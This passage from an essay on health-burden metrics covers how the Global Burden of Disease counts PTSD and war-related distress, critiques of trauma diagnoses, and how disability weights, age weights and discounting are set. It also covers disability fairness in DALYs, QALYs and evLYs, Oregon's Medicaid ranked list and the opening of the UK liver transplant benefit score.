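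If a war begins in a country with no recent surveys, the deaths it causes can raise the estimate for depression, and any error in the death toll can carry over into that estimate. The deaths do not directly raise the estimate for anxiety disorders. For the war to raise that estimate, pollsters would have to be able to keep working and find that people worry more.

The Global Burden of Disease study (GBD) still counts PTSD as an anxiety disorder. The American Psychiatric Association moved PTSD out of that group in the fifth edition of its diagnostic manual (2013), but the GBD mostly follows the previous edition. *The global burden of mental and substance use disorders among adolescents* lists PTSD under anxiety disorders in the 2021 round. The 2023 round kept a single entry for "any anxiety disorder", and PTSD is not listed separately among its 12 mental disorders.

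The GBD counts PTSD cases under anxiety disorders, so they are part of the world's total. But its results don't show how much of the anxiety in Iraq or Sudan is PTSD, or whether PTSD is rising there. A separate estimate is possible in principle, since *The global burden of anxiety disorders in 2010* cites a WHO working paper that gave one for 2000.

Hoppen and colleagues also estimated the burden of PTSD among war survivors, which Carpiniello reports as 3.1 million DALYs in 2019. That number is hard to believe. Their rates imply that about 240 million survivors had PTSD, which works out to about 0.013 DALYs per case. The 2019 figures from Charlson and colleagues imply about 0.11 DALYs for an average case of anxiety, including PTSD, which is about eight times as much.

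### Summerfield's objection

All of these researchers measure suffering by counting diagnoses. The psychiatrist Derek Summerfield thought this was a mistake. In *A critique of seven assumptions behind psychological trauma programmes in war-affected areas* (1999), he argued that most distress in war is an understandable response to terrible events. A woman whose village has burned down has lost her home, her neighbors and perhaps her faith that life is fair. If an aid worker tells her she has PTSD, the problem seems to lie in her mind instead of in what happened to her village. It then looks like a technical problem that outside experts can solve with a short course of counseling.

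The objection is partly about who defines the problem. Summerfield saw little sign that people in war zones were asking for this kind of help, and thought survivors recover mainly by rebuilding their communities. A program that measures success by symptoms could miss this kind of recovery entirely.

*Are We All Post Traumatic Yet?* (Tanous, Hosny and Joseph, 2025) recounts how American psychiatrists who opposed the Vietnam War promoted the idea of a "post-Vietnam syndrome", in part to condemn the war. In 1980 the American Psychiatric Association made PTSD an official diagnosis, which gave doctors and insurers a way to recognize and pay for the disability. This helped veterans get care, but the diagnosis left out the psychiatrists' criticism of the war and made it easier to treat veterans' suffering as a routine consequence of fighting.

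Tanous and colleagues reviewed nine articles that question whether the PTSD diagnosis suits Arab refugees. Several object that the diagnosis assumes a single event in the past, whereas many people in the region live with violence that has never stopped. Others argue that it treats suffering as individual, even when a whole town shares the experience, as when soldiers humiliate people at a checkpoint every morning. The Palestinian public health researcher Rita Giacaman rejects the diagnosis's yes-or-no cut-off and describes people as moving back and forth along a line between "ease" and "disease".

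The reviewers deliberately looked for work that challenged the diagnosis, so these articles do not show how often it fails in practice. Tanous and colleagues object to what the diagnosis leaves out, but they do not deny that refugees have flashbacks, poor sleep and trouble concentrating.

Suppose 10% of the townspeople develop an anxiety disorder because of the checkpoint. If therapists treat all of them successfully, the recorded burden falls to zero, even though the humiliation continues every morning. Closing the checkpoint would also get some credit, because it would prevent new cases, but an official who wanted only to reduce YLDs would have no reason to prefer it to treatment unless it were cheaper. In either case, the measure would not count the suffering of the other 90%.

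### Money, housing and other daily stressors

Another challenge to the focus on trauma comes from psychologists who do count symptoms. The psychologists Miller and Rasmussen proposed that war damages mental health by two routes. People suffer from the violence itself, and they also suffer from what war does to daily life, such as poverty, overcrowding, illness and isolation. In the simplest statistical version of this model,

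$$c=c'+ab$$

where $c$ is the whole effect of war exposure on symptoms and $c'$ is the part that remains once researchers account for daily stressors. The product $ab$ is the part that passes through the stressors, with $a$ the effect of war on stressors and $b$ the effect of stressors on symptoms.

If $ab$ made up most of $c$, repairing homes and paying wages might relieve more distress than therapy would. The evidence is mixed. In Kashmir, Sakeena and colleagues tested financial stress, family stress and poor physical health as possible links between trauma and symptoms, and found only small effects. Other studies have found a clearer role for daily stressors.

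Stressors can matter even when $ab$ is small. Poverty that the war did not cause can still make people depressed, and this effect would not appear in $ab$. Tanous and colleagues cite research in which worry about safety and basic needs affected PTSD symptoms more than the severity of the traumatic events did. Bogic and colleagues found that, among long-settled refugees, stress after migration was associated with both PTSD and depression, and that poverty and low status in the new country were particularly associated with depression.

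Miller and colleagues developed the Afghan Daily Stressors Scale in Kabul to measure these stressors directly. It asks people how stressful they have found 26 problems in the past month. In early 2018, Razjouyan, Farokhi and colleagues gave it to high school students in the northern city of Mazar-e-Sharif, along with a list of war experiences and a scale of depression and anxiety (*War Experience, Daily Stressors and Mental Health Among the Inter-taliban Generation*, 2022).

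The country's security situation was "very stressful" for 56% of the students, but air pollution came next, at 42%. About 29% were very stressed by having nobody to talk to about what was in their heart, and 24% by having a sick relative. Students with more war experiences had worse mental health, as did students with more daily stressors.

Boys had more war experiences, but girls reported more daily stress, depression and anxiety. An aid agency that allocated help by exposure to violence would have concentrated on the boys.

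The study can't show that daily stress made the girls ill, because the team questioned each student only once and a student who is already depressed may find everything more stressful. The stressor scale was also not very consistent for men (reliability of 0.58 out of 1). Most of the students had seen little of the war firsthand, so the balance between violence and daily stress could be quite different in a city under bombardment.

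### Local words for distress

A questionnaire written for American veterans may also measure the wrong things. Abdelhamid Afana studied Palestinian words for terrible events and the distress they cause. *Sadma* is a sudden blow with an immediate effect, *faji'ah* is a tragedy, and *musiba* is a calamity. According to Tanous and colleagues, these experiences can disrupt a family and a whole community as well as one person. A translated PTSD checklist would not distinguish between the three kinds of experience.

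Charlson and colleagues found that many of the studies they reviewed did not report a careful process for translating their questionnaires, adapting them to the local culture or testing whether they worked. They also acknowledge that Western diagnostic manuals assume the same disorders exist everywhere and may not be the most useful way to describe distress in many of the places studied.

Local measures are difficult to compare or combine, though. A score of 42 on the Afghan scale cannot be compared with a rate of *faji'ah* in Gaza, and neither has a disability weight, so neither can contribute to a total such as the DALY. If every country measured suffering in its own terms, nobody could say which war had left the most people in need. A diagnosis makes comparison possible by leaving out some of what is particular to each place.

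Researchers can measure both local forms of distress and diagnosed disorders. Ng and colleagues accepted studies that measured local forms of distress, provided the distress clearly followed a traumatic event. A team could use local words to find people who are struggling, interview them to see who has a disorder, and report both numbers. It could also report average distress scores, because the number of cases will barely change if everyone in a town becomes slightly more distressed but hardly anyone crosses the cut-off.

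Humiliation and deprivation need separate questions for the same reason. The Afghan scale already includes questions about whether people can afford medicine and whether they feel safe at home. The answers are worth having even if they never predict an illness, because a family that can't buy medicine needs help whether or not anyone gets sick.

### Why severe illness still needs counting

Summerfield's criticism is most convincing for people with mild symptoms, who make up about 59% of the cases in the 2019 estimate. Charlson and colleagues accept that the importance of mild disorders in emergencies is debatable, but reply that severe disorders are different and that people who have them too often go without care.

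Someone with schizophrenia whose clinic has closed needs more than a functioning community. That person may have been ill long before the war, so a program that screens only for trauma could easily miss them. Researchers have also neglected psychosis, with dozens of studies of PTSD for each one on psychosis. Both Summerfield's critique and the argument for psychiatric care imply that PTSD has received too much of the attention.

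Morina and colleagues cite reviews that found effective psychological treatments for PTSD in war survivors in low- and middle-income countries, but the gains can be modest. *Economic and health-related quality of life impacts of posttraumatic stress disorder* (Tran, Tran and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 526 people with war-related PTSD at specialist centers in Bosnia-Herzegovina, Croatia and Serbia. After a year of treatment, their quality of life had improved slightly, but they were still dissatisfied with their lives overall. The review gives no figures for an untreated group, so some of them might have improved without treatment.

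Humanitarian guidance has moved toward combining clinical care with social support. In 2007 the Inter-Agency Standing Committee, which coordinates the main aid organizations, issued guidelines on both. The WHO and the UN refugee agency later published a guide to help general doctors and nurses manage moderate and severe disorders. Charlson and colleagues describe a wide consensus that help should also include community self-help, physical security, basic services and ways to earn a living. The guidance, at least as written, includes much of what Summerfield asked for.

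A combined approach still needs good numbers, because staff are scarce. *Psychometric evaluation of the 21-item Depression, Anxiety and Stress Scale (DASS-21)* cites a 2024 survey that put the rate of depression in Afghanistan at 72%. Such a figure may help raise money, but it doesn't help a clinic with two psychiatrists decide whom to see first.

Counting everyone above a cut-off equally can push care toward people with less severe conditions. Suppose a program can relieve either 1,000 mild cases, each with a disability weight of 0.05, or 200 severe ones, each with a weight of 0.5. If donors reward the program for the number of people it treats, it will choose the mild cases. If they reward it for reducing years lived with disability (YLDs), it will choose the severe cases, because relieving them for a year averts 100 YLDs, compared with 50 for the mild cases.

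Good data are scarcest where most of these wars take place. Tran and colleagues reviewed 20 studies of costs and quality of life. Nine came from the United States, where by one estimate PTSD costs $232 billion a year, and none came from Africa, South Asia or the Middle East. In Kashmir, Sakeena and colleagues conclude that the need for psychiatric care exceeds what the health system can provide. They suggest exploring community programs and training non-specialists to provide some of the care.

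## How conditions, ages and future years are weighted

The choice between treating many mild cases and a few severe ones depends on their disability weights. GBD researchers have set these weights in three ways since 1993. Until 2010 they also gave a year of life more weight at some ages than at others, and gave future years less weight.

### The person trade-off

For the first DALYs, in 1993, experts used six classes of disability based on how much a condition limited everyday activities such as work, education and recreation. A panel then gave each class a weight, as Turner and colleagues describe.

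The 1996 revision tied each weight to a choice about whom to help. Using a method called the person trade-off, a panel judged how many people helped in one health state were worth a given number helped in another. The panel had only ten members, all medical experts, to weight 483 health states, according to *Review of disability weight studies* (Haagsma, Polinder and colleagues, 2014). Most of them came from rich countries, according to *Escaping the metric-driven governance trap in global health* (Abdi, Bashir and colleagues, 2026). The panel used the trade-off for 22 conditions and placed the rest by comparison with those.

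The panelists answered two questions about a condition. One was about extending lives. Suppose a decision maker can give an extra year of life either to 1,000 healthy people or to $N$ people who have the condition. Each panelist chose the $N$ that made the two options equally good. A year lived with a condition of weight $D$ counts as $1-D$ healthy years, so the options are equal when

$$N(1-D)=1000, \quad\text{which gives}\quad D=1-\frac{1000}{N}$$

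The other question was about cures. The decision maker can either give 1,000 healthy people an extra year of life or cure $N$ people of the condition for a year. Each cure gains $D$ healthy years, so the options are equal when

$$ND=1000, \quad\text{which gives}\quad D=\frac{1000}{N}$$

The older GBD weight for blindness was 0.60. Under the life-extension formula, an extra year of life for 2,500 blind people is therefore worth the same as an extra year for 1,000 sighted people. Under the cure formula, curing about 1,667 people of blindness for a year is also worth that amount.

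A reasonable person can give answers that imply different weights for the same condition. A panelist who thinks a blind person's life is as worth saving as anyone else's will choose $N=1{,}000$ in the life-extension question, which gives blindness a weight of 0. The same panelist may think curing 4,000 people of blindness for a year is as good as extending 1,000 lives, which gives a weight of 0.25.

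Many people would hold both views, but the DALY allows only one weight per condition, so the panelists had to make their answers agree. If this panelist settles on 0.25, an extra year for 1,000 sighted people counts as much as one for 1,333 blind people. Settling on 0 would mean that curing blindness has no value.

Arnesen and Nord (1999) argued in *The value of DALY life* that this requirement pushed panelists into discriminatory positions on the value of disabled people's lives. They concluded that the weights reflected a forced compromise rather than any clear preference. They also thought the questions were hard to understand, even for trained researchers.

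A letter responding to *The value of DALY life* reports that visiting teams from six European countries had problems with the method at a meeting in Rotterdam. According to the letter, Christopher Murray, who led the GBD, and his colleagues eventually accepted that the life-extension question was a mistake and proposed a new approach. The letter was clearly written from the critics' side, but the GBD did later drop the question.

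### Asking the public who is healthier

A case can be made for asking any of three groups to set the weights. Health professionals know about many conditions, which is why the 1996 panel was made up of them. Patients know their own condition best, but they often adapt to it. People who become paraplegic, for example, tend to suffer badly at first and less as their attention returns to the rest of their lives. Weights based on patients' answers might therefore make a spinal injury look less worth preventing than most people think it is.

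Some researchers use patients' reports. Gabbe, Lyons and colleagues (2016), in *Disability weights based on patient-reported data from a multinational injury cohort*, used reports from 29,770 injured people. But since its 2010 round, the GBD has relied on the general public, whose views arguably should guide public policy in a democracy.

Salomon, Vos and colleagues (2012) describe the new method in *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury*. They surveyed 13,902 adults in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, and another 16,328 people online. Respondents read short descriptions of two people with different health problems and said which person was healthier. In the household surveys, each respondent answered 15 of these comparisons.

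A single answer shows only which of two states someone considers worse. To find out how much worse, the researchers used the amount of disagreement. If two states are about equally bad, people will split evenly, whereas nearly everyone will agree that a mild cold is better than advanced cancer. In simplified form, their model is

$$P(i \text{ judged healthier than } j)=\Phi(h_i-h_j)$$

where $h_i$ is a healthiness score for state $i$ and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. A 50–50 split means that the scores are equal. If 84% of people judge A healthier than B, the scores are 1 unit apart. If 84% also judge B healthier than C, then A and C are 2 units apart, and about 98% of people should judge A healthier than C.

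People disagree when two states are hard to rank, but also when some of them are tired or misread the descriptions. The model cannot separate these causes, so tired or confused respondents will make states look more alike than they are. In a check on 7,810 people who received the same pair twice, 71% gave the same answer both times, compared with the 50% that guessing would produce.

### Linking the scores to death

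The healthiness scores rank health states and show the distances between them, but not how any state compares with death. To find that out, Salomon and colleagues asked some of the online respondents to compare a health program that saves lives with one that prevents a nonfatal illness.

*Estimation of Disability Weights in the General Population of South Korea* (Ock, Ahn and colleagues, 2016) used a version of the same question, in which respondents compare two programs. One prevents a rapidly fatal illness in 1,000 people, and the other prevents a nonfatal illness in a larger number, from 1,500 to 10,000. If a respondent thinks the programs are equally good when the second one helps 5,000 people, the nonfatal illness has a weight of 1,000/5,000, or 0.2. This is the 1996 formula with prevention in place of cure, so the person trade-off still determines the weight of illness relative to death.

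Salomon and colleagues asked this question about 30 states. They then fitted a line between the answers and the healthiness scores, and used it to convert the scores of all 220 states into weights:

$$\ln\frac{D_i}{1-D_i}=\alpha-\beta h_i$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the numbers that fit the answers best. The logarithm keeps every weight between 0 and 1.

This step depends on a much narrower group of people than the rest of the method. Nobody in the household surveys answered the question, and only one of four versions of the online survey included it. Of the online respondents, 93% had some higher education. Salomon and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore can't say whether people in different countries would make the same trade-offs between illness and death.

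A later attempt to fill the gap failed. Salomon, Haagsma and colleagues (2015), in *Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study*, added 30,660 respondents from Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden. Some of them answered the question about the two programs, but an analysis suggested that their answers were not valid, so the researchers reused those from 2010.

The weights can change greatly depending on how they are linked to death. Ock and colleagues compared four methods in South Korea. The first added "being dead" and "full health" to the states in the paired comparisons. The second combined paired comparisons with the question about two programs. In the third, people rated each state from 0 to 100. The fourth was the standard gamble, in which people choose between staying in a state and taking a treatment that will either cure or kill them.

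| Health state | GBD 2010 | Pairs that include death | Pairs and two programs | Rating from 0 to 100 | Standard gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild infection | 0.005 | 0.111 | 0.232 | 0.221 | 0.208 |
| HIV, on treatment | 0.053 | 0.261 | 0.284 | 0.436 | 0.208 |
| Severe diarrhea | 0.281 | 0.614 | 0.348 | 0.485 | 0.366 |
| Terminal illness, no medication | 0.519 | 0.737 | 0.370 | 0.648 | 0.461 |

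The weights from both paired-comparison methods had a correlation of about 0.8 with the GBD's, but the Korean weights for a mild infection are 22 to 46 times as high. A million people with a mild infection at any given time would add 5,000 YLDs a year at the GBD's weight and at least 111,000 at the Korean ones.

The Korean figures for mild states are hard to believe. A weight of 0.2 implies that five years with a mild infection are as bad as losing a year of life. The figures are probably this high because people struggle to compare small problems with death, however the question is asked. The GBD's low weights for mild conditions look more sensible, but they also depend on a fitted line and a fairly small set of answers to difficult questions.

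### Do people in different countries agree?

In 2012, Salomon and colleagues found that people in different cultures agreed much more about how bad conditions are than critics of the 1996 weights had expected. The scores from each survey alone had a correlation of at least 0.9 with the combined results, except in Bangladesh, where it was 0.75. Even between the highly educated online respondents and the respondents in Tanzania, who had the least schooling on average, the correlation was 0.89.

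Earlier studies had found less agreement. *Disability weights from a household survey in a low socio-economic setting* (Neethling, Jelsma and colleagues, 2016) cites a study in Zimbabwe in which health professionals ranked 22 conditions much as the GBD's 1996 panel had, with a correlation of 0.91. The correlation between the professionals and the Zimbabwean public was only 0.34. In another study, of 241 people in 14 countries, the rankings of 13 out of 17 conditions differed significantly between countries. Salomon and colleagues suggest that relying on small, hand-picked groups of informants may have exaggerated such differences.

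Neethling and colleagues tested the GBD's method in Lavender Hill, a poor suburb of Cape Town, using the GBD's own software and descriptions. Weights based on 677 residents' answers shared only 44% of their variation with the GBD's. Residents seemed to care more about physical than mental ability. Their answers gave an untreated broken forearm a weight of 0.488, compared with 0.050 in the GBD, and gave severe intellectual disability the lowest weight of the 51 health states.

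This could reflect real differences in how people live, since a manual worker may lose a job because of an arm that has healed badly. But some results suggest that many respondents were confused. Moderate and severe vision loss ranked as worse than blindness, and losing one arm ranked as far worse than losing both, although the people who had lost both had received treatment.

Residents also answered a separate question about how many years of life they would give up to avoid each of ten conditions. A treated spinal injury at the neck had the highest weight on that question, at 0.700. In the paired comparisons, its weight was 0.306, well below that of the broken forearm. The results of the two methods differed so much that Neethling and colleagues had to use the GBD's weights to set their scale. Their survey therefore can't show whether people in Lavender Hill would compare illness with death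 as the GBD's respondents did. It is stronger support for their request for easier questions than for their conclusion that preferences differ.

A deeper objection is that people agree because the question is narrow. Since 2010 the GBD has asked only about lost health, and Kristin Voigt and Nicholas King are among the critics of this change. Blindness may be much harder to live with in a city without safe pavements or disability benefits than in one that has both. People in the two cities could still agree about whether a blind person is healthier than someone with asthma, because the question leaves out these differences.

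Salomon and colleagues partly agree. They suggest that the focus on health may have contributed to the consistency, and that leaving details out of the descriptions may have exaggerated it. So their surveys are good evidence that people in different places rank health losses similarly, but they don't show that the same condition damages people's lives equally everywhere.

### Why some weights changed so much

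The word "healthier" is ambiguous. A blind athlete who is never ill is healthy in one ordinary sense, so a respondent might judge the athlete healthier than someone with chronic back pain without thinking blindness is the smaller problem. This may be part of the reason the weight for blindness fell by two-thirds in 2010 while the weight for back pain rose. Salomon and colleagues say the switch from welfare to health could partly explain the fall for blindness, and they call for more research into changes of this size.

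| Health state | Before 2010 | GBD 2010 | GBD 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blindness | 0.60 | 0.195 | 0.187 |
| Paraplegia, with treatment | 0.725 | 0.047 | 0.296 |
| Profound hearing loss | 0.33 | 0.031 | 0.204 |
| Infertility | 0.18 | 0.011 | 0.008 |
| Severe low back pain | 0.06 | 0.269 | 0.272 |

The categories do not match exactly between versions. For example, the older weight for paraplegia covered both treated and untreated cases.

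The weights for paraplegia and hearing loss fell sharply in 2010 and recovered much of that loss three years later because the researchers had changed how they described the conditions. To keep the household surveys simple, they had included only conditions they could describe in 35 words or fewer. These short descriptions left out important effects, such as incontinence from spinal injuries and the isolation and difficulty communicating that come with severe hearing loss.

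After the researchers added these details, the weight for complete hearing loss rose from 0.033 to 0.215 and the weight for treated paraplegia rose from 0.047 to 0.296. Paraplegia had previously counted as slightly less bad than a moderate infection. Weights for states common to both rounds had a correlation of 0.992, so the new respondents were not the main reason for the increases.

Adding a detail to a condition's description can also bias its weight. Most descriptions left out the cause, but those for drug dependence mentioned drugs. The weight for dependence on heroin and other opioids was 0.641 in 2010, whereas the older GBD gave drug use disorders an average of 0.25. Salomon and colleagues suspect that some respondents were expressing moral disapproval. If so, stigma increased the measured burden of addiction, and treatment might receive more money for a bad reason.

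Experts also still strongly influence the results. The public weights general states, such as a moderate infection or a disfigurement, and GBD researchers decide which state best fits each disease. According to *Ignored and undervalued in public health*, a review of the weights for syphilis, they base these matches on clinical opinion. Using general states has the advantage that the same disfigurement counts equally whatever caused it. But a poor match can distort the estimate of a disease's burden even if the public's weights are perfect.

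### One hospital, two sets of weights

Chatterjee and Gosselin (2015), in *Estimating the effectiveness of a hospital's interventions in India*, calculated how changing the weights would alter the measured benefit of the same treatments. They studied 3,445 patients at a 106-bed private hospital in Uttar Pradesh. For each patient, they multiplied remaining life expectancy by the risk of death or disability without treatment, the chance that treatment works, and the disability weight. A 30-year-old woman with appendicitis had a remaining life expectancy of 54 years and scored 1 for both the risk without treatment and the chance that treatment works. With a disability weight of 0.326, her operation averted 54 × 1 × 1 × 0.326, or about 18 DALYs.

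With the GBD's 1990 weights, the hospital's surgery averted 11,517 DALYs. With the 2010 weights, the same operations averted 9,401, or 18% fewer. The benefit of nonsurgical care rose by 7%, from 5,168 to 5,537 DALYs. The results for some individual treatments changed much more than these totals.

| Treatment | Cases | DALYs averted, 1990 weights | DALYs averted, 2010 weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cataract surgery | 201 | 2,599 | 156 |
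| Elective caesarean | 636 | 593 | 2,957 |
| Abortion | 172 | 1,649 | 111 |
| Dialysis for chronic kidney disease | 158 | 281 | 1,866 |
| Care for newborns with breathing problems | 164 | 3,053 | 1,883 |

Cataract surgery fell from first to 11th among the hospital's types of surgery. A manager using these figures to decide which operating room to expand would have chosen eye surgery with one set of weights and obstetrics with the other.

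Part of the fall for cataracts comes from Chatterjee and Gosselin's decision to match them to blindness in the 1990 list but to moderate vision loss in the 2010 list. With the 2010 weight for blindness, cataract surgery would have averted roughly 900 DALYs and ranked fourth.

Their method probably also exaggerates how much the weights matter, because it applies the disability weight even when a treatment prevents a death. If appendicitis would otherwise have killed a woman, a standard calculation would count all 54 years. Under that calculation, the weights would affect only the treatments that prevent disability.

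*Dealing with uncertainties in environmental burden of disease assessment* (Knol, Petersen and colleagues, 2009) classifies uncertainty about weights as partly "normative", meaning a matter of values, so more data would not settle which set of weights is right. Abdi and colleagues want people in poorer countries and disability advocates to help revise the weights. This would give a say to people who live with the results, though it would not remove the disagreement.

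### Age weights

Until 2010, GBD researchers also multiplied each year of life by an age weight. For a year lived at age $x$, the weight was

$$W(x)=0.1658\,x\,e^{-0.04x}$$

The weight is zero at birth, peaks at about 1.5 at age 25, and then declines slowly. It is above 1 between the ages of about 9 and 55. A healthy year at age 25 counts for more than two healthy years at either age 5 or age 70.

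The weights were introduced because young children and old people depend on others for support. When a mother of 30 is ill, her children and her elderly parents may suffer too. Defenders added that age weights, unlike weights for race or sex, don't favor one group of people over another, because everyone who lives a full life passes through every age.

That defense does not apply to a child who dies at 5 and never reaches the favored years. The argument from dependence also leads to conclusions few people would accept. If supporting others makes a year of life more valuable, then a parent's year should count for more than a childless person's, and a doctor's year for more than an unemployed person's.

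### Discounting future years

Discounting makes a benefit count for less the later it comes. The GBD used a rate of 3% a year, at which a healthy year ten years from now is worth 26% less than one today, as Knol and colleagues note. If someone dies with $L$ years of life expectancy left and the discount rate is $r$, the discounted loss is

$$\int_0^L e^{-rt}\,dt=\frac{1-e^{-rL}}{r}$$

This gives $(1-e^{-2.4})/0.03$, or 30.3 years, for a newborn who loses 80 years, and 15.0 for a 60-year-old who loses 20. The newborn's loss is therefore about twice the 60-year-old's, instead of four times. No death can count for more than 33.3 years, because the later years of a long life add almost nothing.

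Age weights and discounting pull this comparison in opposite directions. The table assumes that everyone would otherwise have lived to 80.

| Method | Newborn | 25-year-old | 60-year-old | Newborn's loss compared with the 60-year-old's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 80.0 | 55.0 | 20.0 | 4.0 times |
| Age weights only | 85.9 | 58.5 | 14.2 | 6.0 times |
| Discounting only | 30.3 | 26.9 | 15.0 | 2.0 times |
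| Both | 33.0 | 32.5 | 11.0 | 3.0 times |

Before 2010, the GBD both weighted years by age and discounted future years, so the death of a 25-year-old counted almost as much as the death of a newborn, who lost 25 more years.

The best-known argument for discounting concerns delay. Suppose a ministry can spend its budget to prevent 100 deaths now, or invest the money at 3% and prevent 103 deaths next year. If it does not discount, waiting looks better. The same is true next year and every year after, so the ministry never spends the money. Discounting future deaths at 3% removes the advantage of waiting.

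But this argument is about when to spend money. It doesn't show that an illness in 2056 will be any less bad for the person who has it than the same illness today. Discounting also lowers the calculated value of prevention. If a vaccine given to a child now prevents a case of liver cancer in 40 years, a 3% annual rate removes about 70% of the benefit from the calculation.

The economists Sudhir Anand and Kara Hanson objected to both practices in *Disability-adjusted life years: a critical review* (1997). They argued that a measure of the burden of illness should not give the same illness less weight because of the person's age or the year in which it happens. They also thought that the DALY confused measuring how much illness there is with deciding how to spend a health budget.

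The GBD dropped age weights and discounting in its 2010 round, after consulting philosophers, ethicists and economists. The decision accompanied a change in what the DALY was meant to measure, from the social value of averting a disease to lost health alone. The 1996 weights were meant to reflect that social value, and a society might well care more about young adults or about the present. There is no such reason to favor them when measuring only lost health, since a year of blindness is the same loss of health at 70 as at 25.

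Dropping discounting made early death count for more compared with illness. In 2010 the GBD also began to calculate YLDs from the number of people who are ill in the current year, so discounting would affect only the future years lost to death. Without discounting, a newborn's death counts as much as 400 people who are ill for a year at a weight of 0.2, compared with 152 under discounting alone. The change was meant to treat all years equally, but it also reduced the share of the total burden that comes from conditions with few recorded deaths, such as depression.

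Turner and colleagues report that cost-effectiveness studies, unlike the GBD, often still discount the DALYs that a program averts, in line with national guidelines. *Systematic review of general burden of disease studies using disability-adjusted life years* (Polinder, Haagsma and colleagues, 2012) covered 31 older national studies, of which 26 discounted future years and 17 used age weights. Two countries could therefore report quite different totals even if their people were equally healthy.

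### The value of a disabled person's life

The GBD no longer asks anyone to trade disabled people's lives against healthy people's, but the DALY can still lead to the result that Arnesen and Nord objected to. Suppose two people of the same age need an operation that would give each ten more years. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has treated paraplegia, which has a disability weight of 0.296. If either dies, the GBD counts ten years of life lost, so the two deaths add equally to its estimates of burden.

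Saving them does not count equally. The operation averts ten DALYs for the healthy person. For the paraplegic person, it also averts ten years of life lost, but it adds ten more years of paraplegia, which count as 10 × 0.296, or 2.96 YLDs. In general, the benefit of $L$ extra years for someone with a disability of weight $D$ is

$$L-LD=L(1-D)$$

The paraplegic person's operation therefore averts only 7.04 DALYs. At the 1996 weight of 0.725, it would avert 2.75. A hospital that could afford only one operation and wanted to avert the most DALYs would always choose the healthy person. Critics find this doubly unfair, because someone who already has a disability also gets lower priority for unrelated treatment. Federal officials raised a similar objection in 1992 to Oregon's ranked list of medical treatments.

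Changing the weight can't solve this problem, because a higher weight makes curing a condition count for more but extending the life of someone who has it count for less. If blindness has a weight of 0.60, curing it for a year is worth 0.60 healthy years, and extending a blind person's life by a year is worth 0.40. At the current weight of 0.187, the cure is worth 0.187 and the extra year of life is worth 0.813. A group that campaigns for blind people would therefore want a high weight when a ministry is deciding whether to pay for eye surgery, and a low one when a hospital is deciding whose life to save.

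The same issue arises with the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, which counts healthy years gained instead of healthy years lost. In response, the Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, an American organization that assesses the value of medical treatments, developed the equal value life year, or evLY. The evLY values every year of life that a treatment adds at 0.851, the average health of the US population, regardless of the patient's health.

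If a drug gives ten more years to a patient whose disability reduces the value of each year to 0.5, it gains 5 QALYs but 8.51 evLYs. For a patient in average health, it gains 8.51 on both measures. Improvements in quality of life during years the patient would have lived anyway count as they do in QALYs, so curing blindness keeps its full value. The evLY is therefore compatible with the pair of views that the 1996 panelists had to give up, that a blind person's life is as worth extending as anyone else's and that blindness is still worth curing.

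However, the evLY does not account for the quality of the added years. If one drug gives patients ten years in average health and another gives them ten years with severe side effects, both gain 8.51 evLYs, although any patient would prefer the first. The institute reports QALYs and evLYs side by side so readers can see where they differ. An insurer could use the evLY to compare life-extending treatments for people with and without disabilities, and the QALY to choose between two drugs for the same patients.

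## Algorithms that allocate health care by one measure

An insurer that sees both a drug's QALYs and its evLYs still has to decide how to use them. Some health systems have instead used a single number to set the order in which they pay for treatments or offer help to patients.

### Oregon's ranked list

In the late 1980s, Oregon's Medicaid program, which pays for poor people's health care, left out many people below the poverty line. The state decided to cover all of them and to pay for this by covering fewer treatments. A commission would rank the treatments, and the legislature would fund the list from the top until the money ran out.

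The draft of 1990 ranked more than 1,600 pairs, each made up of a condition and a treatment, by

$$\frac{\text{cost}}{\text{benefit}\times\text{years the benefit lasts}}$$

with the lowest result first. The benefit was the expected gain in quality of life on a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (full health), which the commission worked out partly from a telephone survey of about 1,000 Oregonians. The physician David Hadorn published the figures for four of the treatments in 1991. The benefits are rounded, so dividing the columns gives slightly different results.

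| Treatment | Cost | Benefit | Years | Cost per healthy year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capping a tooth | $38 | 0.08 | 4 | $117.6 |
| Surgery for ectopic pregnancy | $4,015 | 0.71 | 48 | $117.8 |
| Splints for jaw joint pain | $99 | 0.16 | 5 | $122.2 |
| Removing an inflamed appendix | $5,744 | 0.97 | 48 | $122.5 |

Appendicitis and ectopic pregnancy, which grows outside the womb, can both be fatal. Yet Oregon's formula ranked tooth capping just ahead of surgery for ectopic pregnancy, and jaw splints just ahead of surgery for appendicitis. For the price of one ectopic pregnancy operation, Oregon could cap about 105 teeth. The formula counted those caps as 34 healthy years in total, about the same as for saving the woman.

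Hadorn thought the formula ignored the strong duty most people feel to rescue a person who will otherwise die, a duty that no number of capped teeth can outweigh. Others blamed the inputs. A benefit of 0.08 does look high for a tooth, and the Korean survey of disability weights also gave values that looked too high for mild conditions. Better inputs would have moved tooth capping far down the list, but they would not have resolved Hadorn's objection. Even at a benefit of 0.008, the formula would treat about 1,065 capped teeth as equal to one life.

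The commission dropped the formula and in 1991 sorted 709 pairs into 17 categories, with treatments for acute, fatal conditions near the top. It then moved individual pairs by hand. The legislature agreed to fund the first 587.

Oregon also needed federal permission, which the health secretary, Louis Sullivan, refused in August 1992. He objected that the ranking still drew on the telephone survey, in which mostly healthy people had judged what life with a disability was worth, and so might violate the new Americans with Disabilities Act. Oregon removed the survey's values, and the federal government approved the plan in March 1993. The state still had a ranked list, but by then it had dropped most of the calculation that was supposed to produce it.

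### The UK liver transplant score

Britain uses a formula to rank patients for liver transplants. Before 2018, as Allen, Taylor and colleagues describe in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, a donated liver went to a transplant center in the donor's region, and the center chose a patient according to estimated need. Since March 2018, a computer program has ranked most adults on the national waiting list each time a liver becomes available from a brain-dead donor. In *National Liver Offering Scheme*, NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs the program, says it expected the program to increase the years of life gained from donated livers and reduce deaths on the waiting list.

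The ranking uses a Transplant Benefit Score, which is roughly

$$\int_0^5 \big[S_1(t)-S_0(t)\big]\,dt$$

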